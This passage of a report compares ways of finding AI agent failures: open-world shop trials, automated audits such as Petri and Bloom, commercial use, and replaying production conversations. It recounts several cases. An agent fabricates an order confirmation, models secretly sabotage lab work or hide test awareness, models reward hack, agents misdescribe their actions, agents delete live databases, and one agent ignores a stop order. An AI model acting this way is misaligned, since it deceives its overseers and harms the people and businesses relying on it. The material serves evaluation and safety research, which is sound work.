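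The discounts and giveaways at Claudius's shop suggested that training a model to be helpful makes it too generous in business, but the same evidence cannot also confirm that explanation. Anthropic says only that it suspects this, so it is not HARKing (presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came first). To test the idea, researchers could run matching shops on two versions of a model that differ only in that training, and record beforehand which version should give more away.

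Andrew Gelman, also a statistician, argues in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025) that both are ways of checking a model of the data. On this view, a graph can surprise people only because they already had some idea of what it would look like. Andon Labs' founders were surprised by the customers' orders because they had pictured an agent analysing snack sales. If Gelman is right, an open-ended trial tests hypotheses that the researchers may never have written down, which makes it difficult to establish afterwards what they expected.

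### What one surprising episode can establish

Andon Labs once confronted an agent about an order the agent claimed to have placed, and asked for the confirmation. The agent sent itself an email that looked like an order confirmation, then forwarded it to Andon Labs as proof. If the founders' account is accurate, this single case is enough to show that an agent with that model, those tools and those instructions can fabricate evidence. That is useful to a business deciding whether to accept an email forwarded by an agent as proof of purchase.

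A single open-ended trial provides very little evidence of how often a failure happens. If researchers name a behaviour in advance, run one trial and see it, the result is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any rate from about 5% of runs to all of them.

In an exploratory trial, nobody has named the behaviour in advance, so even that lower limit does not apply. If an agent has 1,000 possible strange behaviours, each with an independent 0.1% chance of appearing in a run, the chance of seeing at least one in that run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers who will report anything odd will probably have something to report after a single run, but the chance that the same oddity appears in the next run is only one in a thousand. Such an agent would produce a record with many surprises and few exact repeats, like that of the shops.

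The same arithmetic is also a reason to look for rare failures. A behaviour with a 0.1% chance per run hardly matters to one shop, but it would occur about ten times across 10,000 shops.

A single episode also does not establish what caused the behaviour. Backlund says that it is not easy to tell deception from forgetfulness or hallucination. The false confirmation seems closer to deception than most of what his team saw, but he does not attribute clear bad intentions to the agent. Anthropic could not explain why Claudius claimed to be human. To find a cause, researchers would have to change one part of the set-up at a time and run it again. They would also need separate trials to learn whether the behaviour would appear with another model, other tools or less suspicious customers.

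### Earlier searches for unknown unknowns

Machine-learning researchers were looking for unexpected failures well before anyone put an agent in charge of a shop. Much of this work concerned classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories and usually report a confidence level for each answer. Operators know to check low-confidence answers. Researchers call high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns" because nothing warns the operator about them.

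In 2011, Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost described Beat the Machine, a system they built to find such errors. Their classifiers identified web pages containing adult material or hate speech, which advertisers wanted to avoid. Such pages are rare, so people who check a random sample of the pages marked safe will mostly confirm correct decisions. The researchers instead paid online workers to find pages that the classifier got wrong, with larger bonuses for more confident errors. The workers found errors at a higher rate than people checking a sample did, and the errors were more serious in that the classifier had assigned the wrong labels with higher confidence.

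The success rate of people hunting for errors does not show how often the classifier fails on ordinary pages. Similarly, the Anthropic employees who spent months trying to trick Claudius were good at finding failures, but a count of their successes would be a misleading estimate of how the shop would do with ordinary customers.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Eric Horvitz made the search more systematic in 2017. Their method grouped similar predictions that a classifier had made confidently, and a person then gave the correct labels for a limited number of examples. The method drew more of these examples from groups where errors had turned up, but it kept sampling the others. In their illustration, a model had learned from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, so it confidently called a white dog a cat. In tests on text and images, the method found more of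 these confident errors than the alternatives they tested, using the same number of labels.

In 2018, Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld pointed out that the method gave equal credit for every error, so it could use up its budget on near-duplicates. They proposed scoring a set of errors by how much of the classifier's expected workload it helped to explain. A list of shop failures can have the same weakness, since ten ways to talk an agent into a discount are less informative than ten failures of different kinds. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented Dynabench, a platform where people write examples that fool a current model and researchers use them to test and train later models. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar role for open-world evaluations, which can reveal what agents still cannot do as a first step towards new benchmarks.

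These studies are only partly comparable to agent experiments. Everyone in them knew that an error meant a wrong label, and they were looking for where the errors lay. When an agent appoints a customer as chairman of a board it has just invented, there is no wrong label, and someone has to decide whether the behavior counts as a failure.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A long trial produces a list of incidents, and statistics offers a way to estimate how incomplete the list is. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. If a record contains N incidents, and N₁ kinds of incident appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

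chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

If one incident is drawn at random from a record of N, the chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the record is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The next incident should stand in roughly the same relation to the existing record, so N₁/N estimates the chance that it will be of a new kind. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ over all kinds, which is exactly the chance that an incident will be of a new kind when N − 1 have come before it. Calculating N₁/N does not require knowing how many kinds exist.

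Suppose that a shop's operators have recorded 40 incidents, and eight kinds have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 8/40, or 20%. With so few incidents, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points. It is a chance per incident, so the operators cannot use it to predict how long they will wait for a new kind of failure or how serious that failure will be. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

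The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. Suppose three of the eight are an invented payment account, an invented tool and an invented pricing team. If the operators count all three as one kind, fabrication, then that kind has occurred three times. Only five kinds have occurred once, and the estimate falls to 12.5% although the agent has not changed.

A more serious problem is that the method treats incidents as independent draws from a fixed mix, but customers copy one another and the customers themselves can change. If one person discovers a trick and ten colleagues copy it, the record gains ten repeats and looks more complete than it is. At Anthropic, staff grew tired of testing Claudius, and a record from those quieter months might have contained few new kinds of incident and produced a reassuringly low estimate. Then reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* replaced them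 as customers and, according to Kapoor and colleagues, got the agent to give everything away for free. The earlier estimate would have described only how the staff behaved. Replacing the model or giving the agent new tools can also make the record out of date.

Petersson told Fortune that after six months the office shop was doing so well that it "started to become a bit boring". The agent may have improved, or people may have stopped trying so hard to trick it, and a count of incidents alone cannot show which. When Andon Labs moved on to a café, it soon ran into failures that could hardly have happened at the office shop, including an order of 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

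## The view that controlled evaluations would find the same failures for less

Anthropic never established why Claudius claimed to be human. With a simulated copy of the office, researchers could restart the agent a hundred times from the afternoon of 31 March, correct the misleading information about email in half of the runs, and count how often it claimed to have a body. People who prefer controlled evaluations think this would be a better use of money than running the shop for another month, because it would indicate how often the failure happens and what causes it. It would also avoid bothering outsiders, such as the suppliers who received Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails.

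### Rates and causes

Research on goal drift shows what control adds. *Technical Report* (2025) and a later study by Menon and colleagues both tested for drift defined beforehand. Menon and colleagues chose whether a model started with a clean or a drifted history, so they could see the history's effect. Reading the office shop's logs, however closely, can't separate causes that well, because Anthropic kept changing several things at once.

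In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the environment instead. They gave agents 300 tasks, most of them workplace chores or work with documents and video, and in some runs made the tools fail at a controlled rate. The share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share it completed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. A business would care about the second figure, which can't be measured with a single run.

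Repeated runs can also show how common a known behaviour is in a given set-up. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of 12 models 20 times in a fictional AI laboratory, as a research agent that had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of its 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did. At the usual 95% confidence level, Gemini's 11 runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 34% to 74%. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 5% to 100% implied by seeing a behaviour in a single run. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures, partly because they developed the scenario by testing it on a few of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

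Supporters of open-world experiments concede much of this. Kapoor and colleagues accept that other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, and that two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. An agent that repeats the task a year later will find different information on the internet, possibly including a write-up of the first trial. One success is also weak evidence of how an agent would do on a typical attempt. Almost every published open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked something basic, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help or public logs. They accept the loss of standardisation because they think standardised tasks are partly why benchmarks mislead.

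### Exploration does not require openness

Exploration and openness (contact with real people, money or platforms) can occur without each other, though they are easy to confuse because the office shop had both. Claude Plays Pokémon was exploratory but ran in a sandbox. The App Store trial used a real platform, but researchers chose its main measures in advance.

A scored simulation can also reveal unanticipated failures if researchers read its records. Backlund and Petersson (2025) scored each agent in *Vending-Bench* on its net worth. By reading the records, they also found that one agent had tried to contact the FBI over a $2 daily fee, which no scoring rule would have led them to look for.

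### Automated auditing

Exploring simulations is laborious because somebody has to write the scenarios and read the results. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models for most of this work. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation. An auditor model turns it into a scene, playing the user and inventing the tools and their outputs. The target model, the one being tested, responds over many turns. If the target refuses or the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, some specific (deceiving the user) and some deliberately broad (anything that needs attention). The researcher reads the transcripts that look most interesting.

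In the first published trial of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 target models on 111 seeds. It ran each seed with five auditor models, which produced 555 transcripts for each target. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

The seeds mostly describe situations, so an audit can find behaviour that nobody named, but only if somebody thought of a situation that would bring it out. People still do most of that thinking. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on one.

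The whistleblowing results show how confirmatory work can follow exploratory work inside a simulation. During the trial, some targets reported wrongdoing at their fictional employers to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic had already used auditing agents to look for whistleblowing, so the behaviour was not a new discovery. But when the researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, they noticed four factors that seemed to influence its behaviour, and they varied these one at a time across several models. Three had substantial effects: whether the model was acting on its own or reporting to a user, whether the organisation's leaders were involved, and whether there was any wrongdoing at all. The fourth, sinister remarks in the documents, affected only Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1. Some models tried to report a company for putting clean water into the ocean, although the documents explained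 that this was harmless. An open-world version of this experiment would need a company to commit real offences.

A later audit in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the list to 181 seeds. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, which the judge had been told to look for. The transcripts also showed a pattern that the score did not capture, in which Grok 4 would take an action nobody had requested and then misdescribe it when questioned.

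*AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, uses Petri in a more open-ended way. Its auditor runs 106 seeds three times each, for about 318 conversations per model. The judge scores them for concerning behaviour and for "unprompted bizarre behavior", and an investigating agent can then read the top 50. Scoring for bizarreness doesn't require specifying a failure in advance, although the judge still has to recognise the behaviour as bizarre.

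Researchers who already know what they want to measure can use a companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a description of one behaviour, has a model write many scenarios around it, and counts how often the target model shows that behaviour. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, chosen in advance, in 16 models, with 300 conversations for each combination, or 19,200 in all. To check the tool, they gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine. The exception was self-promotion. When they read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so even a highly controlled evaluation produced a small unplanned discovery.

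### What each method costs

The published figures are patchy, and the dollar costs are mostly missing for the methods that are supposed to be cheap.

| Method | What one run or audit involves | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | About 25 million tokens over 5–10 hours | No dollar figure | Backlund and Petersson |
| Petri audit of one model | 555 conversations in the first trial | Often minutes of hands-on work to explore a behaviour; no dollar figure | Anthropic |
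| Bloom test of one behaviour in one model | 300 conversations | A few days' work for all four behaviours; no dollar figure | Gupta and colleagues |
| App Store trial | One run of ten days | About $1,000, plus $50 and eight hours of work for set-up | Kapoor and colleagues |
| AI Village, where agents pursue group goals | Months of continuous running | About $50,000 a year | Kapoor and colleagues |
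| Andon Market | A shop with staff, open since April 2026 | $100,000 given to the agent; rent of $7,500 a month | Observer |

The token count gives a rough cost for Vending-Bench. A run costs about $25 for every dollar the model's developer charges per million tokens. At an assumed average price of $2 per million, a run would cost $50, and the App Store budget would pay for 20 of them. The comparison is a little unfair because the App Store agent raised its own costs by checking for Apple's decision every five minutes instead of the software's default of every 30. Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the scaffold could have cut the trial's cost by a factor of ten.

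Andon Market's rent alone comes to $270,000 over the three-year lease. The $100,000 is harder to interpret, because it was money available to Luna and some of what Luna spends comes back through sales. Nobody has published what Andon Labs spends on supervision, which may well be the larger cost.

The argument depends on the cost per distinct failure, which can be estimated only for the App Store trial, and only crudely. Counting the lost login details, the invented phone number and the app's two visible defects, the cost is about $260 per failure, including the $50 for set-up but not wages. Without the two defects, it is about $525. The automated audits have average scores, but no total cost to divide by the number of failures.

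Even with complete accounts, people would disagree about which failures count as distinct. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had two models sort agents' mistakes into 10 families and 88 finer categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.66 for the families and only 0.30 for the finer categories. The cost per distinct failure could therefore change a lot depending on which model sorted them.

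The economics are easier to see in the abstract. Suppose that a run costs c, that it produces a particular failure with probability p, and that someone notices the failure with probability q when it occurs. If the runs are independent, then

expected cost of finding the failure = c / (p × q).

A $10 simulation can therefore be a hundred times less likely than a $1,000 trial to reveal a failure and still find it for the same money. That is a large margin, and it is the best reason to take this view seriously. But it disappears if p or q is zero in the simulation. (The formula also leaves out the cost of building the simulation, which matters less the more often people use it.)

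### Whether the simulation can produce the failure

In Vending-Bench, customers' purchases are calculated by a formula from prices, the day of the week, the weather and random noise. These simulated customers never ask for a tungsten cube or complain that a discount is unfair, so a thousand runs would not have shown how easily customers could talk Claudius into giving things away.

Petri's auditor could play such a customer, but someone would first have to think of the shop and the kind of thing people ask a shop for. Anthropic recommends real incidents as one source of ideas for seeds, so a failure at a real shop may provide the idea for a simulated one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on actual consequences, such as those of dealing with real people, because it makes up its users and tool results.

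The simulated people are not very lifelike either. When Anthropic compared the auditor's messages with those from human users, the word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the auditor's. A target may detect such clues and behave differently. In the fictional laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

The rates measured in controlled evaluations, supposedly their great advantage, can also depend on what the auditor has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. The study tried four pairings of auditor and target, with about 20 runs for each version of the test. When the auditor could read the target's transcripts from a related benchmark, the average score rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7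 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Supplying only the benchmark's abstract, about a paragraph of text, produced most of the increase. The transcripts did not have this effect when the same behaviour was framed differently.

The rate an automated audit reports depends on the target, the auditor and the instructions. It also depends on how many times the auditor can rewind and try again, so *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) disables rewinding in its experiments. Comparisons within one set-up can still be informative. I would not read 11 out of 20 runs as a forecast for real laboratories, and Lynch and colleagues do not present it as one.

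### Whether anyone notices it

A sandbox can produce 19,200 conversations at low cost, but nobody will read them all, so controlled evaluations rely heavily on automatic graders, which miss many failures. Ye and colleagues kept three separate records of each run: the agent's own trace, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the files it left behind. An ordinary model acting as judge missed 44% of the safety violations that their fuller checks caught.

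Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs on coding, computer-use and science tasks. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and the benchmark recorded the task as solved. People marked the first mistake in each run, and the researchers then asked six leading models to find it. No model found it in more than 26.8% of software runs or 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy was lower on longer runs.

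Open-world experiments have much the same problem, since Andon Labs also relies on models to scan its logs. But researchers with a sandbox can measure how bad the problem is by planting a known fault and checking whether the grader reports it, as Gupta and colleagues did with their ten odd behaviours. They can also improve the grader. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the human labels located mistakes better than the much larger models did.

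### Richer simulations

Defenders of controlled evaluations can answer complaints about crude simulations by building better ones. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds with more concrete detail and added a second model that sends back any implausible move by the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47% in the rate at which targets showed awareness of being tested. The changes also unintentionally placed the opportunities to misbehave later and amid more mundane material, and some targets missed them. A more realistic simulation may therefore need more runs to show the same failure, which would reduce its cost advantage.

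Another approach is to use parts of real deployments. Anthropic reports that giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised its average win rate on realism from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, with no significant change in how often the targets cheated. But when Slater and colleagues supplied a real codebase, the average reward hacking score dropped from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two pairings where the behavior had been common enough to fall. The less realistic scenes may have exaggerated the problem. Or, as Slater and colleagues suggest might happen, a fixed codebase may tie the auditor to one setting and leave it less room to explore.

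The equivalent for a shop would be to build simulated customers from records of what real customers said. These simulated customers might well ask for metal cubes and present forged endorsements from Tim Cook. But someone has to collect the records first, and companies that already use agents to serve the public have far more of them than Andon Labs does.

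## The view that ordinary commercial use finds them anyway

On this view, special trials, such as having an AI agent run a shop, add little to what companies that sell agents learn from their customers. Customers already use agents to write software, answer email and handle accounts, and they complain when something breaks. Their ordinary use covers more situations than any experimenter could arrange, and they pay for it.

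ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About half were for software engineering, and the rest included customer service, finance and online retail. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people. By comparison, Andon Labs' seven office machines had served more than 500 users by August 2025.

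### The rule of three

Drug-safety researchers use the "rule of three" to estimate the highest likely failure rate when no failures have been observed. If n independent uses produce no failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n uses all avoid a failure of probability p, to 5%. This gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

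(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

The same equation gives the number of uses needed to see a failure. If an agent goes wrong in one of every 10,000 conversations, it takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A small shop with 50 conversations a day would need 600 days. A service with 100 million conversations a day would need about 26 seconds, and would have an average of 10,000 such failures a day.

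Someone still has to notice a failure, but a high volume of conversations can compensate when most failures go unnoticed. If only one failure in 1,000 led to a useful complaint, it would take 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of getting one. The large service would reach that number in about seven hours, while the small shop would need more than 1,600 years.

However, a record with no failures is only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The limit also applies only to the kind of use that produced the record, so thirty thousand customers asking an agent for refunds provide little evidence about how it would deal with a supplier.

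### Failures that take weeks

Conversations are the wrong unit to count when a failure takes weeks to develop. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that appear late. *Population Exposure* (1995), the European Medicines Agency's guideline for drugs taken long-term, calls for testing a drug on about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%. The sample size in that calculation is the 100 patients, not the 36,500 days they spend on the drug between them.

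For agents, 100 independent month-long runs without a given failure would likewise support an upper limit of about 3% per run, however many messages the runs contained. One such run would rule out only rates above 95%, a figure that comes from the original equation because the rule of three is too rough for such a small sample. Millions of short conversations would not lower either limit.

It is hard to say how many long runs commercial use produces. In Claude Code, a typical turn (the time the agent works before it stops) lasts about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. These figures do not show that long runs are rare, because a project can involve many turns and an agent's notes can outlast a session. Anthropic also can't count the long runs of customers' own agents, because it can't reliably group those agents' requests into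 sessions.

### What the tests had shown before release

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of what its tests showed before one failure reached the public, though the failure involved a chatbot, not an agent. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

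According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy (a tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy), and no launch evaluation tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

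Full release revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy within about two days, after every formal test had missed it. That supports the argument for relying on commercial use, but OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it.

The A/B test is a bigger problem for this view, because it was ordinary commercial use on a small scale and its result was misleading. OpenAI believes that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, since people can favour agreeable replies. Its A/B tests rely partly on the same kind of rating, so a larger test might only have measured users' approval more precisely.

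Much less is known about the tests that preceded the best-known agent failures. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between live and development databases, as well as a mode in which the agent could plan without touching live code. It is unclear whether Replit had tested how the agent behaved during a freeze.

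Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, first spent weeks trying her agent on a small test inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that people can install on their own computers. It suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. In February 2026, she gave it her real inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, she explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. It carried on after she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", and she had to run to the computer. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

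If Yue's explanation is right, her weeks of testing were evidence for an upper limit on the failure rate with small inboxes, but not with large ones. Real use exposed the problem at once, though a test inbox with enough messages might have done so too, without putting her email at risk.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A single request to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaints that Railway didn't ask for confirmation and kept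 the backups on the same volume as the live data, and that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach beyond the staging environment.

Commercial use had therefore shown that a coding agent could delete a live database nine months before the same thing happened to PocketOS. Replit had changed its own product, but PocketOS used different tools. When companies learn about failures only from their own customers, several may have to discover the same failure.

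Model developers can also be slow to find failures in their own records. In 2026, laboratories found that some of their test runs had reached real systems, in some cases months earlier.

### Who sees the failures and who pays for them

Lemkin, Yue and Crane all posted on X about what had happened to them. A business that quietly restores its data from a backup leaves no public trace, and a customer may never learn that an agent invented something. The companies involved own the logs that would reveal these failures, so outside researchers mostly see the ones that somebody chose to publicise.

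We can't calculate failure rates from these reports either. They include two deleted databases, but nobody has published how many agents had similar access and did no damage. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using spontaneous reports to determine how common a side effect is.

Model developers have better data, but they can misread it. Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades in its sample of tool calls took place, and believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. Finding failures through commercial use also depends on how closely customers watch their agents. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users still pay some attention, since they interrupt the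 agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Customers may not complain about a failure they enjoy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on the person's values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that waited for complaints would learn about deleted databases long before it learned about this kind of failure.

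Failures found through commercial use can also harm the customers of the company using the agent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes disruption to both PocketOS and its customers. Those customers were businesses that had never agreed to test a coding agent and may not have known that PocketOS used one. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

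Open-world experiments also impose on outsiders, as Mona did on its suppliers. But a café experiment can affect only a limited number of people before someone stops it, whereas OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update across ChatGPT in two days. OpenAI has since planned an opt-in test phase for some updates, which would at least let the first users choose to take part.

### Learning from use without reading every conversation

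Companies do not read everything their customers write, partly for privacy reasons. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations with Clio, a tool that uses language models to rate and summarise conversations so that researchers can study patterns without reading the originals. They found a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a rate slightly below that would mean tens of thousands of cases daily.

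Sharma and colleagues had chosen their broad categories beforehand, but the summaries included behaviour that a test designer might well have left out. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and it supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. This is good evidence that ordinary use produces situations few people would think to simulate. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow a person whose dependence grew over weeks of separate chats.

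Incident databases make published failures easier to find, including for people who write tests. Their entries can be tentative or second-hand. In the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the Replit agent "reportedly" deleted the database, and a language model wrote the OECD's summary of the PocketOS case. Such records help show what can go wrong, but they have the same gaps as public reporting.

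### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company with production logs can also use them to test its next model before release. OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from production conversations in December 2025. A larger study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, followed in June 2026. The researchers took conversations with an existing model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write another. They used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and separate graders to estimate how common known kinds would be. After release, they ran the same graders on real conversations to check the estimates.

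The replays in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, with identifying details removed. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was correct in seven.

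The results for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. On average, the replays did no better than simply assuming that the new model would behave like GPT-5.2. A selection of the 20 categories shows how uneven they were, with rates given per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
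| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live service. They had revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before looking at the results that would test them.

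Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal an unanticipated failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. But they showed this only in retrospect, and for one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one kind at about one in 233,000. Williams and colleagues set a higher limit, about one in 35,000, because they assumed the audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds.

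Replays do seem to solve one problem with artificial tests, which is that models can recognize them as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but nearly all of the conventional tests. Outsiders can also try the method using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, though forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

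Replaying conversations is still an impractical way to find very rare failures. It would take about 30 million replays to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change things. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm researchers want to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results. They tried this on 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. A judge model could no longer tell the simulated work from real work when the simulating model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

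Even so, the new model completed only the final turn of a history that an older model had built up, much as in the goal-drift experiments by Menon and colleagues. That can show how the new model handles the older model's mistakes, but not what state its own notes and accounts would be in after a month of running a shop.

A replay also needs earlier conversations that resemble the new use. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not reveal failures that come with new abilities. A company about to let an agent run a café for the first time could replay many chats about coffee, but it would have no record of how the agent handles a supplier's order form.

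## Whether simulated vending machines foreshadowed the shop failures

Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine, on 20 February 2025, less than six weeks before the night Claudius began claiming to be human. They then built the office shop from almost the same code, so it is possible to check whether the cheaper simulation had already shown what later went wrong in the shop.

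The match between the two is imperfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the best results in the simulation, while Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop. (Petersson later recalled the shop's model as 3.5, but Anthropic's report dates from the time.)

### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine. It has to find products, order them by email, get them into the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A sub-agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine. The main agent has a search engine and three places to store notes, and it reads only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours.

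When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o composes the reply from information about that company. Customers exist only as a formula for daily sales, so they can't write to the agent.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model. They also had one person do the job for five hours through a chat window, with the same instructions and no preparation.

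| Operator | Average final net worth | Lowest final net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
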